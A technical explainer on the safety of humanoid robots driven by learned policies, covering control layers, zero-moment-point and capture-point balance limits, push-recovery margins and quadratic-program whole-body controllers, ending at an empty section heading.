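# Safety of humanoid robots with learned behaviour: what balance controllers and safety filters can and cannot assure

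## How a humanoid robot with learned behaviour is controlled

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with two arms, a torso, a head and usually two legs. This shape lets it work in buildings and use tools designed for people. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering society IEEE, gives figures for more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average machine was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, and almost all had a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

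For decades, engineers wrote the control software for humanoid robots by hand. Much of it is now a learned policy, a neural network that maps what the robot senses to commands and learns this mapping from demonstrations or in simulation. Robots of this kind have begun to reach factories. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids had sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that DeepMind did not give the number of trials. These robots pose a safety problem because they are heavy machines balancing on two feet near people, and nobody wrote down the rules by which they move. Engineers respond by putting other layers around the network to limit what it can do. Where those layers can go depends on how a command travels from the network to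 the motors.

### From an instruction to motor torque

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a person asks an Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in its place. Several layers of software turn the request into motor commands, and those closer to the motors generally run faster.

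At the top, a large, slow reasoning model that handles both images and language splits the job into steps and checks whether each one has succeeded. *Helix*, the robot maker Figure's account of an earlier system, explains that this kind of model is kept separate from the layer below because it is general but not fast, while the networks that turn camera images into movement are fast but lack that generality.

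Next, the task policy takes in camera images, the robot's current joint angles and the instruction or step, and produces a target motion for the next moment. The usual type of task policy is called a vision-language-action model. In *RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the target consists of only 49 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's base, torso, head and two hands, a forward speed, a turning speed, and an open-or-closed command for each hand. The task policy in *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) predicts short stretches of motion ten times a second, and the software blends them into a stream of 50 targets a second.

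The robot may not be able to carry out such a target without falling. The whole-body controller, the software that coordinates all the joints at once, has to keep it balanced. If the target moves both hands forward with a full watering can, the controller moves the hips back to compensate, a movement the task policy left out. The controller reads the joint angles and the motion of the trunk, and it outputs a target angle for every joint. In Song and colleagues' system, it does this at 50 Hz. Some whole-body controllers compute these angles from a physical model of the robot, and others are learned. Engineers call a learned controller that follows a reference motion a tracking policy.

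At the bottom, a small controller at each joint converts the target angle into a torque, typically 1,000 times a second. Nearly all of them use the same proportional-derivative (PD) law:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_{\text{des}} - \dot q)$$

Here τ is the torque, q the measured joint angle and q_des the target angle, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding speeds. The stiffness K_p pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the damping K_d slows it like a shock absorber. Many systems set the target speed to zero, as *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) does for a simulated humanoid, so that the damping term opposes any motion. The software then limits the torque to what the motor can deliver.

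A knee joint with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian receives 10 newton-metres of torque when it is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target. If holding up the body takes 20 newton-metres, the knee comes to rest 0.2 radian from its target. A target angle is therefore closer to a torque command than to a prediction of where the limb will be. A safety check based only on target angles can pass a command that moves the arm somewhere other than its target. For this reason, *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) analyses commands at this level as torques.

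Designers can also build limits into the control law's inputs. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) scales the policy's output so that an output of 1, with the joint at rest in its default position, commands a quarter of the joint's maximum torque. This scaling reduces the load on the motors, but it does not account for the robot's balance, a table in front of it or a person beside it.

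The division into layers varies. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a task policy that issues joint targets at 200 Hz and a learned whole-body controller below it that runs at 1,000 Hz. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts such layered designs with end-to-end ones, in which a single network maps language to joint actions. An end-to-end design has no intermediate target motion, so engineers have one fewer place to inspect or correct what the robot is about to do.

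### How policies learn, and what training leaves open

Learning from demonstrations starts with a person steering the robot. In Song and colleagues' setup, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset, and the system maps the operator's head, hands, torso and base onto the robot's and records the motion 30 times a second. Training then adjusts the network until its output in the recorded situations is close to the recorded command.

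The weakness lies in the words "in the recorded situations". A small error takes the robot into a position that the recordings do not cover, the next command is less reliable there, and the errors compound. Song and colleagues put this into an inequality, which holds for any policy that imitates a teacher (a person or another policy), provided that small changes in action have only limited effects on the outcome:

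$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; L\,T\,\big[\,\epsilon_{\text{fit}} + B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(d_\pi, q)\,\big] + \Delta_{\text{teacher}}$$

The left side is the policy π's shortfall in expected task reward against the best possible policy. On the right, ε_fit is the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the teacher's in the training situations. TV is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the distribution of situations the policy leads to, d_π, and the distribution in the training data, q (unrelated to the joint angle q above). B is the largest possible mismatch, T the number of decisions, L the sensitivity of the outcome to an error, and Δ_teacher the teacher's shortfall.

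More recordings of the same kind reduce ε_fit but not the TV term, which falls when the training data include corrections in the situations the policy reaches. Song and colleagues added such corrections, human interventions and some reinforcement learning, and raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 20.5% to 89.7% with about an hour of further training per task, though about one attempt in ten still failed. Every quantity in the inequality except the constants is an average, so a policy can have a very small shortfall and still do something dangerous in a rare situation.

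Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. The policy tries actions, a formula gives each outcome a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. Developers do this mostly in simulation because a robot learning to balance falls many thousands of times. Figure trained the whole-body controller of Helix 02 simultaneously in more than 200,000 simulated environments whose physical properties varied, and had it imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement.

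A designer can subtract reward during training whenever an arm hits the torso. This discourages collisions but does not rule them out. The policy may still collide occasionally if this improves tracking enough to outweigh the penalty, or it may receive a motion for which training with the penalties did not prepare it. Morton and colleagues tested this in simulation with TWIST2, an existing tracking policy. When they gave it a motion in which the operator's arms crossed, the robot's arms collided at once. Even when they first corrected the motion so that the arms in it never touched, the policy could still produce a collision because it follows its reference only approximately.

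*北京人形发布通用全身控制模型* (赵, 2026), a news article on a new whole-body controller, reports that policies trained in simulation lose much of their stability under real loads and on irregular ground, and describes this as an industry-wide problem. Newer controllers narrow the gap between simulation and the real world. The controller presented in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Lu, 2026) succeeded in 81.3% of its terrain tests, over four times the rate of the best competitor, but still failed in almost one in five.

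Neither method produces a list of things the policy will never do. An engineer can point to the line in a conventional program that caps the speed of an arm, but none of the ten million adjustable parameters in Figure's whole-body controller corresponds to the rule "keep the hand below head height". Developers also cannot test every possible input, because a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Song and colleagues use, consists of 150,528 numbers. Developers acknowledge this limit. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training distribution among its known weaknesses. A guarantee that a robot will never do something therefore requires another component to check or override the policy.

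### What happens when the power goes off

The ultimate override for an industrial arm is a safety circuit that cuts the power and makes brakes clamp the joints. The arm then stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. Prather and Keller call this a very conventional safe state for fixed arms, but warn that a humanoid's locked pose must be assumed to be unstable.

A standing person constantly makes small corrections at the ankles and hips, and takes a step when these are not enough. A two-legged robot does the same through its motors. If it loses power, its legs fold unless brakes lock the joints. With its joints locked, the robot still topples if its centre of mass is not above the support polygon (the area on the ground enclosed by its points of contact), as may well be the case in mid-stride. Even if it stays upright, it can no longer step to keep its balance when somebody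 bumps into it.

Engineers call such a robot dynamically stable. In ISO/CD 25785-1, its draft safety standard for industrial robots of this type, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A safe stop for a walking robot therefore normally keeps the motors powered until the robot reaches a posture it can hold. If the battery runs out or the computer fails, the robot cannot reach that posture first, and a machine weighing 60 kg or more falls on whatever is next to it.

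### Three questions about safety

People who ask whether a humanoid is safe may mean whether it will stay upright, whether it will avoid people, or whether a contact or a fall will injure someone. The word "stability" can confuse these questions. Prather and Keller point out in their report that it can mean that a system settles into an equilibrium, that a robot acts without harming anything around it, or that it walks without falling over.

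Keeping balance, avoiding contact and preventing injury are separate problems. A robot can stay balanced while its forearm hits a worker in the face. It can fall in an empty aisle without hurting anyone, and a light robot with a soft surface might bump into people repeatedly without injuring them. A measure that helps with one problem can also make another worse. A quick sidestep that prevents a fall may carry the robot into a bystander, and cutting power to protect someone who has come too close may make the robot fall on them.

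Wheeled warehouse robots mostly avoid contact with people by measuring the distance to them and stopping when it gets too small. Melonee Wise, chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, argued at a 2025 trade show that this approach suits humanoids poorly because their whole value lies in going out and touching things (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise also distinguished cooperative safety, where a person and a robot share a space but do not handle the same objects, from collaborative safety, where both may touch the same object at the same time. Wise said that no humanoid offered even cooperative safety at the time.

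Research on physical safety has similar divisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, covers work on avoiding collisions through better perception, on compliance (joints or surfaces that give way on contact), and on control that copes with hardware faults and falls.

### Where the safety layers sit

Each protective layer acts at a particular point on the path from instruction to torque, and its position determines which errors it can catch.

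| Position | Safety layer | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the task policy | Reasoning model | Refuses unsafe instructions; calls for a stop when a person comes near | Avoiding people |
| Between task policy and whole-body controller | Filter on the target motion | Changes the target as little as possible to keep it within set limits | Avoiding people, staying upright |
| Inside the whole-body controller | Balance control | Chooses joint targets that keep the robot on its feet | Staying upright |
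| In place of normal balance control, once a fall is unavoidable | Fall protection | Shapes how the body lands | Injury and damage |
| Between whole-body controller and motors | Filter on joint commands | Changes the torques that the commands would produce | Avoiding people, staying upright |
| In the joint controllers | Torque limits and compliance | Cap or soften the force of a contact | Injury |
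| Outside the main computer | Stop button, separate sensors and safety PLC | Order a stop and, in the end, remove power | Avoiding people |

The top layer interprets the scene most broadly, but its reliability is the least assured. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the similar function in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card therefore leaves balance, force control and collision-free motion to lower-level controllers, and also recommends hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions work with a known, low rate of dangerous failure.

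Filters sit lower down and have a narrower task. Many use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or higher as long as the robot is in an acceptable state. A filter above the whole-body controller can correct only the controller's inputs. Morton and colleagues had a robot make a chopping motion towards a table and corrected the target so that the hand would stop short of the surface, but the tracking policy overshot and the hand crossed the limit. A second filter below the policy, acting on the torques, prevented this. This second filter needs more information, including a model of the robot's masses and of which feet are on the ground.

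The outermost layer is a safety PLC, a separate industrial computer that runs only protective functions, so a crash in the robot's main software does not disable it. In an industrial arm this independence is complete, because the PLC can cut the power without the main computer. In a humanoid the PLC can order a stop, but the robot can come to rest on its feet only if the whole-body controller keeps working, and that controller may be a learned network running on the same computer whose failures the PLC is meant to guard against. Prather and Keller's report concludes that balancing actions are part of the safety system and fall under functional safety. In 2025 it found no test method that could validate them.

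## The physical limits of balance

A walking robot told to stop can come to rest on its feet only if its current position and speed still allow it, given gravity, the size of its feet and the grip of the floor. No controller, learned or computed, can overcome these limits. Vukobratović and Borovac (2004) point out in *Zero-Moment Point* that every joint of a humanoid has a motor but the contact between foot and floor does not. The robot can influence that contact only by moving the body above it. Its motors push parts of the robot against each other, but only outside forces can speed up or slow down its centre of mass. On an open floor, these forces are gravity and the push of the floor on the feet.

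### What the floor can do

The floor can only push up on a robot's feet. This pressure is spread over the soles, but a single force at one point, the centre of pressure, would have the same effect. Because the floor can only push, this point cannot leave the support polygon. When the robot stands on one foot, the support polygon is the outline of the sole. When it stands on two, the polygon is the area inside a rubber band stretched around both soles. The robot moves the centre of pressure with its ankles. Pressing the toes down shifts it forward, which slows a body that is tipping forward.

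Engineers often work with a closely related point, the zero-moment point (ZMP). The floor's reaction can have a turning effect, or moment, about each of three axes. Friction takes care of the vertical one, which would twist the foot on the spot. The two horizontal ones would tip the foot over, and the ZMP is the point where both are zero:

$$M_x = 0, \qquad M_y = 0$$

As long as the foot rests flat, the ZMP and the centre of pressure coincide. To check a planned motion, an engineer calculates where the ZMP would have to be, ignoring the size of the feet, and compares that point with the real support polygon. If the point lies outside the polygon, the floor cannot supply the force that the motion needs. The real force then acts at the edge of the foot, and the robot rotates about that edge. The further out the point lies, the stronger the tipping moment. Vukobratović and Borovac call a point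 outside the polygon a fictitious ZMP. They add that real soles are slightly soft, so the edge is a narrow strip on which a robot has some chance of regaining its balance.

Vukobratović and Juričić presented the idea of the zero moment point in 1968 for a mechanism with pinpoint feet. The name followed in the early 1970s, and researchers often cite Vukobratović and Stepanenko's *On the Stability of Anthropomorphic Systems* (1972) for it. The first practical use came in 1984, when the WL-10RD robot from Ichiro Kato's laboratory at Waseda University walked with dynamic balance.

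The floor also pushes sideways, through friction. This horizontal force can reach at most the vertical force times the coefficient of friction μ before the foot slides. When the vertical force equals the robot's weight, the floor can therefore decelerate the robot at no more than μ times g, the acceleration due to gravity. Controllers that compute balanced motion treat these contact limits (no lift-off, no slip, a bounded centre of pressure) as constraints, as in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026).

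### Static and dynamic balance

When a robot stands motionless on a level floor, its centre of pressure lies directly below its centre of mass, so it can stand still as long as its centre of mass is above the support polygon. Engineers call this static stability, and a robot that moves very slowly can rely on it too. To walk this way, the robot would have to shift its whole weight over one foot, lift the other foot and put it down before starting to shift its weight again.

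When people and most humanoids walk normally, the centre of mass moves beyond the supporting foot, and the body tips forward until the other foot lands. A rule that kept the centre of mass over the feet at all times would therefore prevent normal walking.

*Biped Walking Pattern Generation by using Preview Control of Zero-Moment Point* (Kajita, Kanehiro and colleagues, 2003) illustrates dynamic balance with a cart on a table that has a very small foot. If the cart stands still near the edge of the tabletop, the table tips over. If the cart accelerates outwards at the right rate, its wheels push the tabletop inwards and the table stays upright for a while. A walking robot likewise accelerates away from its supporting foot, and has to put the other foot down before it goes too far.

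The static rule is also too lenient in some cases because it ignores speed. A robot whose centre of mass is exactly over its feet will still fall if it is moving fast enough and does not step.

### The linear inverted pendulum

A humanoid has dozens of joints, but a much simpler model describes its balance fairly well. The linear inverted pendulum treats the robot as a single point mass that stays at a constant height on a massless leg. Kajita and Tani (1993) derived the model for motion in a vertical plane in *Study of Dynamic Walk Control of a Biped Robot on Rugged Terrain*, and Kajita, Kanehiro and colleagues (2001) extended it to three dimensions in *The 3D Linear Inverted Pendulum Mode*.

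Let x be the horizontal position of the centre of mass, z₀ its height, m the mass and p the centre of pressure. Gravity turns the body about p with a moment of mg(x − p). Since the total moment about p must be zero, the body's acceleration has to balance it:

$$m g\,(x-p) = m z_0\,\ddot x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot x = \omega^2 (x-p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z_0}$$

The further the body is from its centre of pressure, the faster it accelerates away from it. The robot can choose only the centre of pressure, p, in this equation, and p has to stay inside the support polygon.

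Kajita's group compared the simplified model with a detailed simulation of HRP-2P, a humanoid 154 cm tall and weighing 58 kg. During a short walk, the ZMP positions from the two differed by up to 2.3 cm forwards and 1.6 cm sideways. Correcting the planned motion for the expected difference reduced these errors to 1.2 cm and 0.4 cm.

### The capture point

The pendulum equation leads to a test that includes speed. Add to the position of the centre of mass its speed divided by ω:

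$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot x}{\omega}$$

This is the capture point. Differentiating it and inserting the pendulum equation gives

$$\dot \xi = \dot x + \frac{\ddot x}{\omega} = \dot x + \omega (x-p) = \omega\,(\xi - p)$$

and rearranging the definition gives

$$\dot x = \omega\,(\xi - x)$$

The centre of mass moves towards the capture point, while the capture point moves away from the centre of pressure. If the robot places its centre of pressure exactly on the capture point, the capture point stays where it is and the centre of mass comes to rest above it. If the robot can place its centre of pressure further out than the capture point, the capture point moves back towards the middle of the foot. But if the capture point has left the support polygon, the centre of pressure cannot reach it, and the gap between them keeps growing. In this model, a robot can therefore recover without stepping only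 while its capture point is inside the support polygon.

Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006), who worked out the idea for push recovery in *Capture Point*, define it as a point on the ground that the robot can step to in order to come to a complete stop. They derive its position from a quantity that stays constant while the centre of pressure does not move:

$$E = \tfrac12 \dot x^2 - \tfrac12 \omega^2 x^2$$

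Here x is the body's distance from the foot. A body moving towards the foot passes over it if E is positive, stops short and falls back if E is negative, and comes to rest exactly above it if E is zero. E is zero when the foot is ẋ/ω ahead of the body.

*HULK* (2026) notes that a capture point outside the support polygon does not necessarily mean a fall, because in walking the next step changes the polygon. It still uses the distance between the capture point and the polygon in training a learned controller. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) includes both the capture point and the position of the centre of mass in the reward. Such rewards can teach a policy to use the available margin well but cannot enlarge it.

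### How hard a push a standing robot can take

Take a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m high. Then ω is the square root of 9.81/0.9, or about 3.3 per second. Suppose its feet reach 0.15 m ahead of the centre of mass. Someone pushes it from behind. It stays up without stepping if the capture point remains within those 0.15 m:

$$\dot x_{\max} = 0.15 \times 3.3 \approx 0.5\ \text{m/s}$$

Multiplying this by the mass gives an impulse of about 35 newton-seconds, equivalent to a 350-newton push lasting a tenth of a second.

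Suppose a learned policy stretches both arms towards a shelf and shifts the centre of mass 0.05 m forward, leaving only 0.10 m. The limit drops to about 0.33 m/s, or 23 newton-seconds, so the arm motion alone has used up a third of the margin. A safety filter with a barrier function on the centre of mass can restrict such shifts.

The robot's reaction time also limits the push it can withstand. While the centre of pressure stays put, its distance from the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωt), doubling every ln 2/ω, or about 0.2 s. If the robot takes 0.1 s to detect the push and move its centre of pressure, the distance grows by 39%, and the largest push it can withstand falls from 35 to about 25 newton-seconds. With a delay of 0.2 s, it falls to about half of the original 35.

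Villa, Englsberger and Wieber (2019) found that a balance controller does not have to run as fast as possible. Their paper, *Sensitivity of Legged Balance Control to Uncertainties and Sampling Period*, examines the small, persistent errors of ordinary walking on Toro, a humanoid built at the German Aerospace Center. With their best feedback setting, updating the balance feedback more often than every 216 ms (the doubling time for this robot) did not reduce the largest error. In simulation, performance was satisfactory up to that interval and deteriorated sharply at 232 ms. The real robot walked well with updates every 51 and 120 ms, but at longer intervals large arm movements triggered its emergency stop.

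The precision requirement was stricter. Villa and colleagues calculated that if the estimated capture point can be wrong within a band 1 cm wide, and the robot's model adds an error of the same size, the centre of pressure can stray over a band 9 cm wide, the full width of Toro's foot. Their analysis does not cover a sudden hard push, where a late reaction still reduces the margin, as calculated above.

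The foot's width also sets the limit for sideways pushes. When a robot with feet 9 cm wide stands on one leg, with its centre of mass over the middle of the foot, it has 4.5 cm of support on either side. At Toro's ω of 3.2 per second, a sideways speed of 0.14 m/s is enough to make it step or fall.

### Steps, arms and handholds

A step moves the robot's support polygon. According to Pratt and colleagues, the robot has to step when its capture point leaves the support polygon, and the new foothold has to cover the capture point. If the swinging leg cannot reach that far, the robot needs at least two steps to stop, and it may not be able to stop at all.

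Koolen, de Boer and colleagues (2012) developed this into a general theory in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion, Part 1*. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can come to a stop from it in N steps or fewer. This can be worked out backwards, because a robot that can stop in two steps only has to reach, with its first step, a state from which it can stop in one. For the pendulum model with feet, moving in a straight line, this gives

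$$d_N = c + (\ell + d_{N-1} - c)\,e^{-\omega T}, \qquad d_0 = c$$

where d_N is the furthest the capture point can be ahead of the ankle when the robot starts N steps, c is how far the foot reaches ahead of the ankle, ℓ is the longest step and T is the time a step takes. The exponential factor accounts for the capture point running ahead while the foot is in the air.

Suppose the robot in the example starts with its centre of mass above its ankles and can take steps of 0.6 m in 0.3 s each.

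| Steps the robot can take | Highest speed it can recover from | Impulse for a 70 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 m/s | 35 N·s |
| One | 1.23 m/s | 86 N·s |
| Two | 1.50 m/s | 105 N·s |
| Three | 1.61 m/s | 112 N·s |
| Any number | 1.67 m/s | 117 N·s |

The first step more than doubles the speed from which the robot can recover, and each further step adds less. Above 1.67 m/s, the feet cannot catch up with the capture point however many steps the robot takes, and the robot falls with several hundred joules of energy. If each step takes 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s, the one-step limit drops from 1.23 to 1.02 m/s. All these figures also assume a clear floor, since the robot cannot step where a box or a person is in the way.

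Rotating the arms and trunk is a second way to recover balance, as when people windmill their arms. The pendulum model leaves this out because it treats the body as a point mass, which cannot rotate. Pratt and colleagues therefore replaced the point mass with a flywheel that represents the trunk and arms. When the trunk pitches forward hard, the floor pushes the centre of mass backwards in reaction. The single capture point then becomes a capture region, because the robot can stop by stepping on any of several footholds.

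In one simulation, a 25 kg biped with point feet, which could not shift its centre of pressure, was pushed so that it moved at 0.2 m/s. It lunged with its trunk and regained its balance in about 0.3 s without stepping. With this robot's limits of 100 N·m of hip torque and 135° of rotation, lunging is calculated to widen the capture region by about 7 cm in each direction. A stronger motor gives diminishing returns because the trunk must stop before the end of its range, and braking it pushes the centre of mass forward again. Too much torque also makes the feet slip.

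Pressing a hand against a wall can help more, if one is within reach, because the wall supplies a force that the floor alone cannot. Vukobratović and Borovac had already suggested leaning on nearby objects, or going down on all fours, as an emergency measure. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (McCrory, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a bracing reflex built for a humanoid called Alex. A depth camera on the robot's head finds flat surfaces. When the capture point strays more than 3 cm from its planned position while standing, or 4.5 cm while walking, the software picks a spot for the hand within 10 ms.

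To compare possible spots for a hand, the software needs to know how much further each would let the robot shift its effective centre of pressure. Calculating this exactly requires solving a series of optimisation problems that account for friction and motor strength. McCrory and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the answers about 40 times faster. In simulation, Alex withstood on average 89% more impulse with its hands than without them, and 17% more than when it used the nearest reachable surface. When the real robot was pushed while standing, it steadied itself in 43% less time with this method than with a simple choice of spot. The calculation limits the hand's force by friction and motor strength but leaves out how much force the surface can bear, so it would overrate a light shelf or an unlatched door.

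### Loads, slippery floors and uneven ground

The margins calculated so far apply to an unloaded robot on a good, level floor. If the 70 kg robot holds a 10 kg box 0.4 m in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 10 × 0.4/80 = 0.05 m, as much as in the example with the outstretched arms. A controller that is given the box's weight can lean the robot back to offset this shift. If the controller's model treats the box as empty, its estimate of the capture point is wrong by 5 cm, five times the error band that Villa and colleagues considered typical.

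Friction affects stepping more than standing. In the pendulum model, the line from the centre of pressure to the centre of mass must not lean further than friction allows:

$$\frac{|x-p|}{z_0} \le \mu$$

Pushing the centre of pressure 0.15 m forward while standing requires a friction coefficient of 0.17. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.1, the robot can still absorb 0.45 m/s without stepping, down from 0.50 m/s. Recovering from 1.23 m/s in one step requires a coefficient of at least 0.44, because the centre of pressure has to be about 0.4 m ahead of the centre of mass when the foot lands. On a wet or oily floor, the foot may slide away as it takes the robot's weight. The robot then has to slow down over several shorter steps, which takes more room.

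On uneven ground, only the parts of the sole that touch the ground count towards the support polygon. If a cable or a stone leaves 5 cm of support ahead of the robot's centre of mass instead of 15 cm, the robot can absorb a forward speed of only 0.17 m/s without stepping. Gaps and edges also rule out some of the footholds that a recovery step might need.

The pendulum model also applies to slopes. Kajita and Tani showed that the horizontal motion follows the same equation when the centre of mass travels along a sloping line as when it travels along a level one. *Capturability-based Pattern Generation* (2018) extends the analysis to a pendulum of variable height, for terrain where the height has to vary more freely. It demonstrates the method in simulation, with calculations fast enough for real-time use.

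All of these calculations require the robot's mass distribution and the friction and shape of the ground. A camera can estimate the ground's shape before the foot lands, but force sensors in the sole can measure friction only once the foot is carrying weight.

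## Whole-body controllers that solve for balanced motion

A model-based whole-body controller calculates joint torques hundreds or thousands of times a second. Each calculation finds the torques that bring the robot closest to a requested motion without exceeding the limits of the motors or the forces the floor can provide. This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The survey *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots* (2022) describes QPs as nearly universal in reactive control, with solution times from hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds.

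### One control step

Lee and colleagues tested their controller on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 1.8 m tall, weighs about 100 kg and has 33 joints. Every half millisecond, the controller estimates the robot's posture and speed from joint measurements, a motion sensor in the pelvis and force sensors in the ankles. It also receives desired motions for the hands, feet and torso, which can come from a planner, a human operator or a learned policy.

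Each desired motion is a task, and the controller turns it into a desired acceleration:

$$a_i = \ddot x_i^{\text{ref}} + K_d\,(\dot x_i^{\text{ref}} - \dot x_i) + K_p\,(x_i^{\text{ref}} - x_i)$$

This is the same spring and damper as in the joint controllers, applied to a hand or the centre of mass instead of a joint. *Experimental Comparison of Whole-Body Control Formulations for Humanoid Robots* (Sovukluk, Zambella and colleagues, 2025) used a K_p of 150 for the height of the centre of mass, so an error of 2 cm produces a desired acceleration of 3 m/s².

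The controller then looks for accelerations q̈, contact forces f and torques τ that fit together and come as close as possible to all the desired accelerations. The program below follows Sovukluk and colleagues' version, with a small cost on torque and the joint limits that many other controllers include:

$$\min_{\ddot q,\,f,\,\tau}\ \sum_i w_i\,\lVert J_i\ddot q+\dot J_i\dot q-a_i\rVert^2 + w_\tau\lVert\tau\rVert^2$$

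subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
M\ddot q+h &= S^{\top}\tau+J_c^{\top}f && \text{(equations of motion)}\\
J_c\ddot q+\dot J_c\dot q &= 0 && \text{(feet on the ground stay put)}\\
|f_x|,\,|f_y| &\le \mu f_z/\sqrt2,\quad f_z\ge 0 && \text{(no slipping, no pulling)}\\
\tau_{\min} &\le \tau\le\tau_{\max} && \text{(torque limits)}\\
\ddot q_{\min} &\le \ddot q\le\ddot q_{\max} && \text{(joint limits)}
\end{aligned}$$

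Here q contains the trunk position and the joint angles. The matrix J_i converts joint speeds into the speed of the hand or foot in task i, and J_c does the same for the contact points. M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, h combines gravity and the forces that arise from motion, and S selects the motorized joints. The weights w_i set how much each task counts.

For TOCABI, the program has 84 unknowns: 39 accelerations (33 joints and six directions of trunk motion), 33 torques, and six components of force and moment at each foot. Six of the 39 equations of motion contain no motor torque, so the contact forces alone have to satisfy them, which is how the physical limits of balance enter the calculation.

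The factor √2 in the friction limit keeps the total sideways force within μ times the vertical force even when both its components are at their maximum. If the program applies these limits at each corner of the sole, the centre of pressure also stays inside the sole. Lee and colleagues instead write the limits for the whole foot and bound the moments that would tip or twist it. TOCABI's feet are 30 cm long, so the centre of pressure can move at most 15 cm forwards or backwards from the middle. A foot carrying 500 N can therefore resist a forward or backward tipping moment of at most 75 N·m.

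M, h and the J matrices are fixed numbers once the controller has measured the robot's state. The unknowns appear only in linear equations and limits, which makes the program quick to solve. Some robots receive the resulting torques directly, while others receive joint positions that the software calculates from the accelerations. Lee and colleagues send the torques and add a PD correction at each joint to overcome friction. When they kept only the PD correction, TOCABI fell while trying to balance on one leg.

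### Strict and weighted priorities

Tasks often conflict. A robot can bring its hand closer to a distant shelf by leaning forward, but leaning moves its centre of mass away from the balance task's target. The designer has to decide which task takes priority.

With weights, both do. Suppose the hand task calls for the centre of mass to accelerate forward at 2 m/s² and the balance task calls for no acceleration. The program minimises

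$$w_{\text{hand}}\,(a-2)^2 + w_{\text{bal}}\,a^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{2\,w_{\text{hand}}}{w_{\text{hand}}+w_{\text{bal}}}$$

If balance has ten times the weight, the centre of mass still accelerates at 0.18 m/s². With a hundred times the weight, the acceleration falls to 0.02 m/s², but no finite weight brings it to zero.

With strict priorities, the controller solves the balance task first and uses only the remaining freedom for the hand task. The centre of mass then has zero acceleration, and the hand moves only as far as the arm can take it without changing that. *Momentum Control with Hierarchical Inverse Dynamics on a Torque-Controlled Humanoid* (2014) ranks physical consistency first, balance and motion tracking next, and tasks that use up any remaining freedom last.

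Strict priorities are more likely than weights to make a task impossible, even though they seem the obvious choice for safety. *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) notes this drawback, but also that weights need more tuning because every task can disturb every other. Sovukluk and colleagues, for example, had to set more than 40 parameters per controller for a robot that only had to jump a few centimetres.

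Many controllers combine the two approaches. They treat the physical limits as constraints, which the solution must satisfy, and put the weighted tasks in the objective function. The position of the centre of mass is usually one of these tasks. Such a controller guarantees that the modelled floor could supply the forces it plans, but not that the robot will stay upright.

### How far a request can push the robot

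A learned policy that supplies hand and torso targets affects only the desired accelerations a_i, which appear in the cost function, so none of its outputs can change the constraints.

The 70 kg robot from the earlier examples has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. Suppose its heels reach 0.10 m behind the centre of mass, and a policy commands a lunge that would accelerate the centre of mass forward at 2 m/s². According to the pendulum equation, the centre of pressure would have to be 2/10.9 = 0.18 m behind the centre of mass, well beyond the heels. The contact limits stop it at 0.10 m, which limits the acceleration to 1.1 m/s². The floor then pushes the robot forward with 76 N instead of the 140 N the lunge would need, and the hand lags behind its target.

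Experiments show the same behaviour. *Impact-aware humanoid robot motion generation with a quadratic optimization controller* (2020) describes a test in which a humanoid's hand was deliberately given an excessive speed of 0.8 m/s for striking a surface. The program found a lower speed that kept the predicted shock to the joints within their limits, and the robot did not fall. In Lee and colleagues' test, TOCABI stood on one leg while its left hand was given a target 60 cm further out and 60 cm higher. The hand followed accurately until it was almost 62 cm from the shoulder, the limit the designers had set, and went no further. Without that limit, the arm could have straightened completely, and near that position even a slow outward motion of the hand requires the elbow to turn very fast. A separate, smaller QP enforced the reach limit by correcting the joint speeds before the torque calculation.

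The controller enforces only the limits its designer has specified. If a target is within reach and keeps the robot balanced, the controller follows it unchanged, even if a person's head is in the way.

### Why a solution now may not exist half a second later

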